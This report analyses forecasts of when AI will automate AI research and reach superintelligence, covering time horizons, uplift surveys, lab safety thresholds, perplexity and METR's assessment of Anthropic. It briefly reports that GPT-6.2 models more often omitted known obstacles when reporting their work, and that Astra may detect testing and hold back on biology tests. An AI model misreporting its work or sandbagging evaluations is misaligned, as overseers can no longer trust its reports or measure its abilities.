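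Naam finds a far larger gap at the 80% standard. From company data, he calculates that AI reliably completes real tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizon he gets by converting index scores is 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using skilled programmers who don't specialize in the particular job. A specialist might finish up to ten times faster.

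The length of real work tasks that agents can complete does grow rapidly at lower reliability. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to those figures gives a doubling time of roughly three to five months and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours in October. If the horizon doubles every four months from there, it reaches one year around the beginning of 2030, about a year and a half later than in the table. This estimate is rough because it rests on only four percentages, and success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

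The target horizon could also be too high. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that a horizon of about six months would be enough to double the speed of a company's research. Models would reach that horizon in early 2028 if the fast doublings continued through 2027. But METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was already close to twofold in October 2026, when the trend implied horizons of a week or two. Either AI speeds up research well before it can do long projects alone, or METR's estimate of the speedup is too high.

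### If the doublings themselves get faster

All these dates assume a constant doubling time. Many forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before, which they call superexponential growth. Todd gives the usual argument that a model that can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough for a project of several weeks should be able to manage one of several months. A reader of his essay replied that people don't work this way, because being able to deliver a feature in a few weeks doesn't make a junior developer ready to lead a project with a million lines of code.

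Even a small effect moves the date a lot. Suppose the first doubling after February 2026 takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The one-year horizon then arrives in November 2027 instead of July 2028. If each takes 20% less, it arrives in June 2027. The total time for *n* doublings is

T = D × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

where *D* is the length of the first doubling and *r* is the ratio of each to the last. As *n* grows without limit, the total approaches *D* ÷ (1 − *r*), which is 40 months when *r* is 0.9. On this assumption the horizon becomes infinite in June 2029, meaning that the model would be as likely to succeed at a task of any length as at a short one. This is less absurd than it sounds, because an AI that can do everything an engineer can do has no length at which it starts to fail. But a few years of noisy data can't distinguish a ratio of 1 from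 a ratio of 0.9. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point about acceleration on thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*: small differences in how fast it builds can change the dates dramatically.

### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive. It prefers the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the group extrapolates the excess over 1, which is AI's contribution. If uplift rises from 1.5 to 2, that contribution doubles from 0.5 to 1, while the programmers' total speed rises by a third.

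Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift would be 2 in August 2026, that its excess over 1 would double every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in May 2028.

The current uplift is hard to estimate. METR measured it at between 1.04 and 1.2 in an experiment, but thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 on average. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date in spring 2029, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

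The doubling time comes mostly from Anthropic's surveys of its employees, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model behind the later survey, had arrived ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. If employees always exaggerate by the same proportion, the growth rate is distorted less than the level, but both are wrong if employees have come to exaggerate more over time.

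The revenue method uses what customers pay, which is harder to inflate than a survey answer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* finds that the leading company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. The method starts with a guess at how much revenue the leader will have when it first builds an automated coder, converts that into an index score, and works out when the index will reach it. For example, if the revenue target were ten times the present figure and the index rose 15 points a year (both invented numbers), the milestone would be a year away.

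However, the revenue target is little more than a guess, and revenue can grow for reasons unrelated to capability, such as a company using more of its chips to serve customers. The authors expected growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold a year as their central estimate. Todd adds that the leading companies' combined revenue growth had been accelerating partly because Anthropic, which grew faster than OpenAI, had become a larger share of the total.

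### The simulation behind the group's dates

The AI Futures Model uses these trends to set up a simulation. The simulation starts with forecasts of how many chips and human researchers the leading company will have, then steps forward in time. At each step, effective compute determines how capable the AI is, including how much of the coding it can do and how good its research taste is. These two abilities determine how quickly the company finds better algorithms, which raise effective compute for the next step. In the model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of index points.

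The group runs the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. In August it also began to include the time needed to train a new model before better algorithms take effect, which made the fastest runs less common. Each author then adjusted the output by judgement. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Their final forecasts for that milestone, assuming that development goes as fast as the technology allows, were far apart:

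| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo had already moved his median to an earlier date twice. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved it from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the spring.

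### The November calculations

After its report on Anthropic, METR calculated dates for an SAR in several ways. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index, capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, which would mean that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, and it used this figure in its calculations. The figure measures the pace of progress, not labour uplift. Experiments also need chips, so staff who work 1.7 times faster speed up the whole company by much less.

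| Method | Main evidence | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste | METR's estimate of the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Surveys of AI company staff | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's ratings of its own research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | METR's estimate, the index and, in one version, staff surveys | July or December 2027 |
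| Filtered AI Futures Model | METR's estimate | Median of February 2027 |

The research taste method assumes that AI will keep getting better at choosing experiments at its recent rate, with no further acceleration. It still gives an earlier date if progress has already sped up. In a hypothetical example, an AI three steps below the best researchers would need 18 months to reach their level at its old rate of two steps a year, but only nine months at a new rate of four. The July and September dates differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters.

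The labour uplift method extends the trend in how much faster staff say they work. It gives the latest date of the five methods, even though Lifland and colleagues think such reports may be too optimistic. They also think assuming exponential growth may be too cautious, so the two errors could partly cancel.

Anthropic's automation levels measure how much of each research task its Claude models do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said the share of work Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. A straight line from 1% through 26% reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 99% around June 2027. The group's date lies between the two, and with so little history, the choice of curve affects the date more than the data do. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. People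 still supervise the work that Claude leads, so even a 100% share might fall short of an SAR.

Each new index point seems to increase uplift by a larger percentage than the last, and the fourth method assumes that this percentage will keep growing linearly. To use invented numbers, a point that once raised uplift by 2% might now raise it by 5%. If staff surveys are accurate, the method gives a date of December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, growth has been steeper and the date is July. A separate toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson also implies an SAR in 2027, provided that better software alone can sustain the acceleration.

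### Filtering the simulation

The earliest date comes from filtering the full simulation. The group took its existing model and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for an SAR in those runs was February 2027. In a typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, so it needed less improvement than in the simpler taste calculation. The simulation also lets automation speed up further progress.

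Filtering is a standard way to update a forecast, but here it left very few runs. Even in Kokotajlo's August version, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4%, or fewer than 40 runs in 1,000. In those runs, several uncertain quantities all happened to favour fast progress, and the February date depends on how such unusual runs continue.

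A result this unlikely under a model is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster was 80% sure of the model beforehand, and thought the observed speed-up had a 4% chance if the model was right and a 30% chance if some unknown alternative was. After the speed-up, the forecaster's confidence in the model should fall to about 35%, because 0.8 × 4% is 3.2%, 0.2 × 30% is 6%, and 3.2 is about 35% of the 9.2 total. Filtering doesn't account for this, because it only selects the best runs of a model that may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why their model had missed the speed-up but reached no firm conclusion.

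A second filter gave later dates. The group estimated that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.2 times in May 2026, and kept only the runs that matched both the May and November figures. Most of the runs that matched November alone had started lower in May and climbed more steeply, so they also reached an SAR earlier. The group itself forecast that an SAR would likely arrive sometime in 2027, which is more cautious than the February median.

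### How many independent methods are there?

Three of the five methods that point to 2027 or 2028 use METR's estimate of the speed-up in AI R&D at Anthropic, so the agreement among the five is weaker confirmation than it looks. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, at 1.3 times the old pace, all three dates move later. The estimate also depends on a few recent models. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the measured acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it.

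The labour uplift method and one version of the calculation per index point rely on staff surveys. Infobae reports that METR considers Anthropic's recent surveys very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not a gain for the whole company. The automation ratings are a separate measurement, but they also come from Anthropic. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a METR researcher's forecasting model from early 2026 as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so that model does not provide an outside check on the simulation.

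The group's methods had also agreed in August, when time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for an automated coder. He took this as a reason to be more confident, but he had chosen the parameters for all three methods, and the rest of the simulation was the same for each. The group said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but could not rule out an unconscious bias towards their existing views. Less than three months later, METR's report surprised everyone in the group.

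METR's time horizons are the most independent check, because they cover several companies and use neither staff opinions nor Anthropic's ratings. Extrapolating them to a one-year target at recent doubling times gives a date between late 2027 and mid-2028, broadly in line with the November results. That match depends on the choice of target, since a ten-year target gives a date between September 2028 and August 2029.

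The November dates also depend on how good AI's research taste already is, and the evidence conflicts. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Designing a useful evaluation is closer to what an SAR would have to do. If METR's result better reflects AI's research taste, AI was still well short of a median researcher in late 2026, and the research taste and filtered-model dates are too early.

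## Which measurements would show that a lab is on track?

A lab is on track if, by a given date, its AI has reached the level that a published timeline gives for that date. Without such a timeline, a company can claim every year to be on track for superintelligence by 2030, and nobody can show that it is wrong until 2030 is over.

To judge whether a lab is on track, we need a forecast of the path as well as the end date, because paths with the same end date can differ widely halfway. Suppose there were a scale (none exists) on which AI stood near 0 at the end of 2026 and superintelligence is 100. A forecaster who expects steady progress to 100 at the end of 2030 would expect a score of about 50 at the end of 2028. One who expects the score to double every year to the same end point would expect 25. A lab at 35 would be behind on the first path and ahead on the second. Most people who expect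 superintelligence by 2030 also expect progress to accelerate, so they can explain away a slow year as the early part of the curve unless they have said in advance how much progress that year should bring.

### Inputs, process and outputs

An observer can measure what a lab puts into its research, how it does the work, and how much better its models get. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 such metrics and recommends using several together because no single one tracks automation perfectly.

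The main input is compute. In *AI 2027*, the first major fictional model, Agent-1, is trained with 4 × 10^27 FLOP, 200 times as much as GPT-4. Real training runs have probably grown less. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed in February 2026 that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. They were very unsure because companies don't disclose these figures. Models still improved a great deal that year, so a lab may be making progress even if its largest training run hasn't grown. Growth in a lab's total chips can overstate its progress if the new chips go to serving customers, so Chan and colleagues want companies to track how they divide their compute among different uses.

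They also suggest tracking the capital share of research spending, roughly the share that pays for computing rather than people. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year on researchers and $1 billion on running AI agents, and two years later it still spends $1 billion on researchers but $9 billion on agents. The capital share has risen from 50% to 90%, as one would expect if agents were taking over the work. But it would have risen just as much if the extra $8 billion had paid for bigger experiments designed by the same researchers. Telling the two cases apart requires the lab to report spending on agents and experiments separately.

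Measures of the research process show more directly how much of the work is automated. AI research involves choosing ideas, designing experiments and writing their code, running them, and analysing the results. On a path to superintelligence by 2030, AI would do more and more of each stage without help, and people would probably give up the choice of direction last. Researchers would spend less of their time doing the work and more of it checking, and the lab would let its agents make bigger decisions alone, such as whether to start a $10 million training run, rather than only having them fix bugs on request.

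The share of code that AI writes is the most quoted process measure and one of the worst, because it could be close to 100% whether a lab is on a path to superintelligence by 2030 or by 2050. Suppose a team's engineers write 10,000 lines a week, then start using AI to add 40,000 lines of tests, charts and throwaway scripts that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI now writes 80% of the team's code, but the engineers still write their 10,000 lines. Even if AI took over all the coding and did it instantly, a researcher who used to spend 40% of the week on code would work only about 1.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6).

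The share of research tasks that AI completes without help is more useful, but the list of tasks changes. A lab with good agents will create more work that suits them, which raises the share even if the agents haven't improved. The lab could avoid this by listing everything its researchers did in, say, one month of 2025 and checking each year how much of that list AI can do. Someone other than the AI also has to judge whether a task is complete. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found the two models it released in November 2026 were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

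Employees may also interpret a staff survey's question differently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a tenfold uplift should mean that a researcher thinks, reads and types ten times faster. An employee might instead picture having nine extra colleagues and also answer "10", though that would help much less, because ten people do not get ten times as much done as one. Randomised comparisons of people and AI would be better evidence, but Chan and colleagues note that they take far more effort than a questionnaire.

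The most direct evidence is how much capability a lab gains per month. On a path to superintelligence by 2030, this rate would at least hold steady, and on the faster paths it would rise. A benchmark that models have almost mastered can hide such a rise. If each new model makes half as many errors as the last, scores go from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%. The gains shrink from 10 points to 2.5, so steady progress looks like a slowdown. Existing benchmarks also mostly test software engineering and barely test whether a model can choose a good research question.

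Measurements of the same model can conflict. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-6.2 Astra, the stronger of OpenAI's November models, made a huge jump on a test of how quickly it can get a small language model trained, but was barely ahead of the weaker GPT-6.2 Sol on OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index. He could not tell whether its index score was above the trend. OpenAI also found more signs that Astra can detect when it is being tested, and Mowshowitz suspects that it held back on some biology tests. If models do this on research tests too, a lab could be further along than its scores suggest.

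### The thresholds that labs have written down

Several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have defined levels of AI-driven research in their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which it clarified in April 2026 after readers found the wording unclear. According to Cotra's summary, the version in force since July sets two conditions for reaching the threshold. First, Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the increase plausibly comes from AI automating the research rather than from, for example, more chips.

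In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its share offering document that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. A company can be sued for misleading investors in such a document, so the statement carries more weight than a remark in an interview. But lawyers also include many warnings in these documents about things that never happen.

Cotra thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic and did not see the unredacted report. She relies on METR's findings that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main cause. On the numbers alone, it is a close call. METR's estimate of 1.9 compares progress in the year to October 2026 with the previous twelve months, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline, which could be higher. If an index rose 10 points in the earlier year but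 had once sustained 12 a year, a rise of 19 points would be 1.9 times the first rate but only 1.6 times the second.

The policy's wording favours Cotra, however, because it counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects, and "plausibly" is a low bar for the cause. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch AI's index, so Mowshowitz sees at least some chance that part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up. This is the better objection, because catching up could meet the first condition without meeting the second.

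OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats AI self-improvement as one of three capabilities that could cause severe harm. In the April 2025 version, a model is rated High if it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is rated Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would judge that a model had reached Critical if it was a superhuman research agent, or if it produced a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months.

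OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates GPT-6.2 Astra High, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to outsiders. Sol did not reach High, and neither did the three models covered by OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* earlier in the year. The tests behind the rating asked the model to find out why past experiments had failed, write faster code for OpenAI's chips, shorten the training of a small model, improve an existing one on a fixed budget, and compete on machine-learning problems. In each test, someone else had already chosen the problem. Mowshowitz thinks these tests are good enough when combined with the experience of people who use the model inside OpenAI.

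One would expect a High rating in late 2026 whether superintelligence was coming by 2030 or much later, since a lab can have excellent assistants for years without being able to replace its researchers. A Critical rating would be far stronger evidence that a lab is on track, because it requires five times the 2024 pace of progress or an agent better than human researchers. The November card has a chapter on tests for High self-improvement but none on tests for Critical, so outsiders have little idea how OpenAI would determine that a model had reached Critical.

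### Perplexity

OpenAI would like the industry to compare models instead by how well they predict text they have never seen, as *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees most other techniques as ways to use the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor.

A language model reads a text piece by piece and gives a probability to every possible next piece, or token. The log-perplexity is the average surprise at the tokens that really come next:

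log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ log p(correct token)

where *N* is the number of tokens and Σ adds up the logarithms for all of them. Perplexity itself is *e* raised to this power. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the typical (geometric mean) probability is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

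Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the levels at which OpenAI saw new abilities. The middle column gives these levels as typical probabilities, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
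| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing maths questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | More new abilities expected, kind unknown |

The probabilities in the table differ little because most tokens in a program, such as closing brackets, are easy enough that even an old model gets them right. The remaining gains come from the few places where a correct guess requires understanding what the program is for.

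Perplexity has advantages over compute as a measure of progress. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a count of chips would miss. Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure among several. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* likewise recommends using it "alongside other evaluations" to set shared limits on development.

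*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) lists several weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki admits. Developers use different training data and test texts, and OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, so nobody else can reproduce them. Letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity that any model could reach, so nobody can say how much progress remains.

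Two further problems would arise even if companies used the same test text. Companies split text into tokens differently, and a model that uses longer tokens has more to guess each time, so it would look worse even if it predicted the text equally well. Measuring surprise per character would fix that. It would be harder to correct for AI-written code, which may be easier for AI to predict. If new test material contains more of it each year, perplexity could fall without any gain in ability.

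The measure has no dated targets against which to judge whether a lab is on track. OpenAI has published its progress over time, but Pachocki gives no date for reaching the 0.68–0.70 window. He says only that an avalanche of fundamental advances in this first stage of training could come "as soon as 2027". OpenAI's curve steepened in 2026, but the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. A faster fall in perplexity would therefore show the acceleration that a test like Anthropic's requires, but not whether automation caused it.

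### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the best example of a predicted path that people can grade, because it gives numbers and months for its predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They gave each quantity a pace multiplier, where 1 means that progress was as fast as in the scenario, 0.5 means half as fast, and 2 means twice as fast.

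Two of their examples show how this works. The scenario predicted that OpenAI would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. The company reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so progress was about a third of the predicted pace. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model scored 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or roughly a fifth of the predicted pace on a simple calculation. Forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated progress. Their typical prediction for the end of the year was 88%, and the result was 81%.

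OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, was higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and they thought most of the events it described were on schedule. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data.

In the scenario, the stretch from full automation of coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, which runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, which matches the dates that Lifland and Kokotajlo give. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. However, they expect growth in compute and staff to slow, and when they allowed for this at the 65% pace, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

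These grades depend partly on judgment. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category. Averaging over the individual predictions, which they consider a worse guide, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Using 84% instead of 65% would move the forecast for superintelligence about a year earlier, to mid-2028. The grade for time horizons also depends on which curve one uses, because the graph that the group first published contained an error. Progress had been 0.66 times as fast as on that graph, but 1.04 times as fast as on the corrected curve.

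They rated AI's speed-up of software research as behind schedule, mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point. They now estimated that AI was helping about as much at the end of 2025 as they had originally thought it was helping when the scenario began. Nine months later, METR's report on Anthropic led them to move their forecasts earlier. An average over the past is slow to reflect such a change. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the 19 months from April 2025 to November 2026 would cover about 14 months of the scenario. If the pace then doubled to 150%, the remaining 19 months of the scenario would take less than 13, making up the lost time by the end of 2027. So a score of 75% is compatible with arriving on time if the acceleration is real and lasts.

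### Checkpoints for 2027, 2028 and 2029

A checkpoint is informative only if a lab is much more likely to pass it when superintelligence is coming by 2030 than when it isn't. In an example with invented probabilities, an observer starts out 30% confident that superintelligence is coming by 2030. One checkpoint is AI writing 99% of a lab's code by the end of 2027. If the lab has a 95% chance of passing it when superintelligence is coming by 2030 and an 85% chance otherwise, a pass should raise the observer's confidence only to 32%. Another checkpoint is the arrival of an automated coder by the end of 2028. If the chances there are 80% and 20%, a pass should raise confidence from 30% to 63%, and a miss should lower it to about 10%. The difference between the two kinds of evidence doesn't depend on the exact values.

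In February 2026, Lifland's median estimate of the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about two years, and Kokotajlo's was about one. To reach superintelligence by the end of 2030, a lab would therefore need an automated coder by the end of 2028 by Lifland's estimate, or by the end of 2029 by Kokotajlo's.

GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the capabilities index in September 2026. If the best score kept rising by 14 or 15 points a year, as it has recently, it would reach about 186 at the end of 2027. At the slower rate from before 2024, it would reach about 177. Comparing the actual score with these projections can show whether the pace has held, but not how far away superintelligence is.

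In the last column, "forecast" and "target" mark published dates, and "derived" marks a calculation or judgement based on published figures. All entries under "behind" and "uninformative" are derived.

| End of | On track | Behind | Uninformative | Basis for "on track" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | A lab has an SAR | AI still chooses experiments less well than a median researcher | AI writes nearly all of a lab's code | Forecast: AI Futures Project, November 2026 |
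| 2027 | Best index score of about 186 or more | Below about 177 | A score in between, or a record on one nearly mastered benchmark | Derived from Epoch AI's trend |
| 2027 | Outside reviewers find a doubled pace, mostly due to AI, at two or more labs | Anthropic's pace has fallen back to its 2025 level | Staff say they work many times faster | Derived from Anthropic's threshold |
| 2028 | AI does research from question to result, or builds its successor, without people | People still have to rescue most long projects | A lab announces an "automated researcher" by its own definition | Target: OpenAI, March 2028. Forecast: Clark, 60% |
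| 2028 | A lab has an automated coder | No lab is close to having one | A lab hires fewer programmers | Derived from Lifland's two years |
| 2029 | A lab has an SAR | No lab has an automated coder | Labs have record revenue and more chips | Derived from Kokotajlo's one year |

The first row tests the AI Futures Project's forecast and is stricter than a 2030 date requires. If a lab has no SAR at the end of 2027 but its AI chooses experiments about as well as an ordinary researcher, it would have missed that forecast but could still reach superintelligence by 2030. Missing the last row would be much more serious, because to arrive by 2030, superintelligence would then have to follow full coding automation in less than a year, which is faster than Kokotajlo's median.

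Outsiders could fill in only the index row from public data, because the other rows depend on what companies disclose. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals, so that companies need not reveal their position to competitors. The measurements would also be harder to interpret if a lab deliberately paused training of its best models, because it would miss checkpoints it could have met.

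## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

By late 2026 AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic a good deal, though outsiders can't tell precisely how much. METR's assessment of the company, published on 5 November, is the most detailed evidence available. OpenAI has disclosed more of its own data, which points to a less dramatic change. Its researchers hand far more work to AI agents than they did in the spring, but its published figures don't show that its models are improving twice as fast. In the few research tests that outsiders have run, agents working alone have mostly done badly.

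### What METR did at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether some obstacle would soon stop it. According to METR's list, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi, the information Anthropic shared included test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it had trained past models, spending on AI agents, and data on which employees had contributed which improvements. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which covered many topics but left out the most sensitive ones.

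Two Anthropic researchers met often with METR's team, collected data for it, ran analyses and gave feedback. METR believes that nobody at the company knows more about measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. Their help probably prevented misunderstandings, but it also means that the company under review did some of the analysis. According to the Associated Press, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and computing credits to run them.

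METR's team had not expected a large effect. They write that a marked acceleration would be surprising because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on ever more compute. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. So METR's expectations are unlikely to explain why it found a doubling.

### How solid is the doubling?

The main finding is a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This wider range makes sense because the confidence interval mostly reflects scatter in the scores, and the index itself could be a poor measure of progress.

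Much of the answer depends on models that the public has never used. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic gave METR data on three of them under codenames. It finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

Without the internal models, a sceptic can argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old pace. A single jump can look like a lasting acceleration. If an index normally rises 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds 9 more, it rises 19 points that year, 1.9 times the normal rate, and then 10 again the next year. Mowshowitz, who always doubted the single-jump account, thinks the internal models rule it out because they continue the steeper trend. They are good evidence against it, but Anthropic trained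 all three within a few months of each other, so they can't show whether the steeper trend will last.

Anthropic's own estimates had been rising before METR published. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from about six weeks earlier, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, which didn't include the unreleased models that METR added to reach 1.9. Because the first figure is a minimum and the last includes more models, the three don't measure a rise from 1.5 to 1.9 in six weeks.

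The index also covers only what METR calls well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Companies can train models on such tasks far more easily than on open-ended ones, so capabilities may have improved less on the messier work that makes up much of research. METR gives this as one reason its estimate could be too high. It also gives reasons the estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and that AECI had at times understated growth in the models' real-world impact.

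### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but this estimate is very uncertain and applies to October 2026, not the whole year. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

The guess matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what AI itself contributes. If *p* is the total pace relative to the earlier period and *s* is AI's share of the increase, then

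pace with AI's contribution alone = 1 + *s* × (*p* − 1)

METR says only that AI is probably responsible for a majority, so 50% is a natural lower value to try.

| Total pace | If AI caused 50% of the increase | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

The November forecasts used a value near the middle of the right-hand column. But METR's stated uncertainty is also compatible with the top row, where AI adds 15–24%, which is what Greenblatt expected before anyone had seen the data.

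METR based its guess partly on its confidence that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was still adding compute, but compute growing at the same rate as before would not explain why progress sped up. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, though METR found them hard to interpret.

With training compute ruled out, the acceleration could still come from other inputs, such as more staff, more computing for experiments and more spending on data. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of the gain came from AI. Their finding and METR's could both be right, because some of the extra money pays for AI agents. If Anthropic spends another $100 million on agents that speed up its research,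 an economist could credit the spending and METR could credit the AI. If the money goes to new staff and bigger experiments instead, AI deserves less credit. Anthropic hasn't published enough data to separate the contribution of AI agents from that of new staff and bigger experiments.

Another weak point is the baseline, Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025. METR concedes that this growth may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Naam, like Mowshowitz, thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which is easier than leading because a company that is behind can copy methods that others have shown to work. That advantage ends once the company draws level, so another year of data should settle whether catching up explains the speed-up.

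### What outsiders can't check

METR's report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic's redactions. METR's findings depended on the removed material, and its agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose both the removal and that dependence. The public version relies mainly on AECI. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger. But METR writes that much of the hidden evidence allows several plausible readings and that researchers on both sides are very unsure how to fit it together, so an outsider who saw everything might be no more certain than METR.

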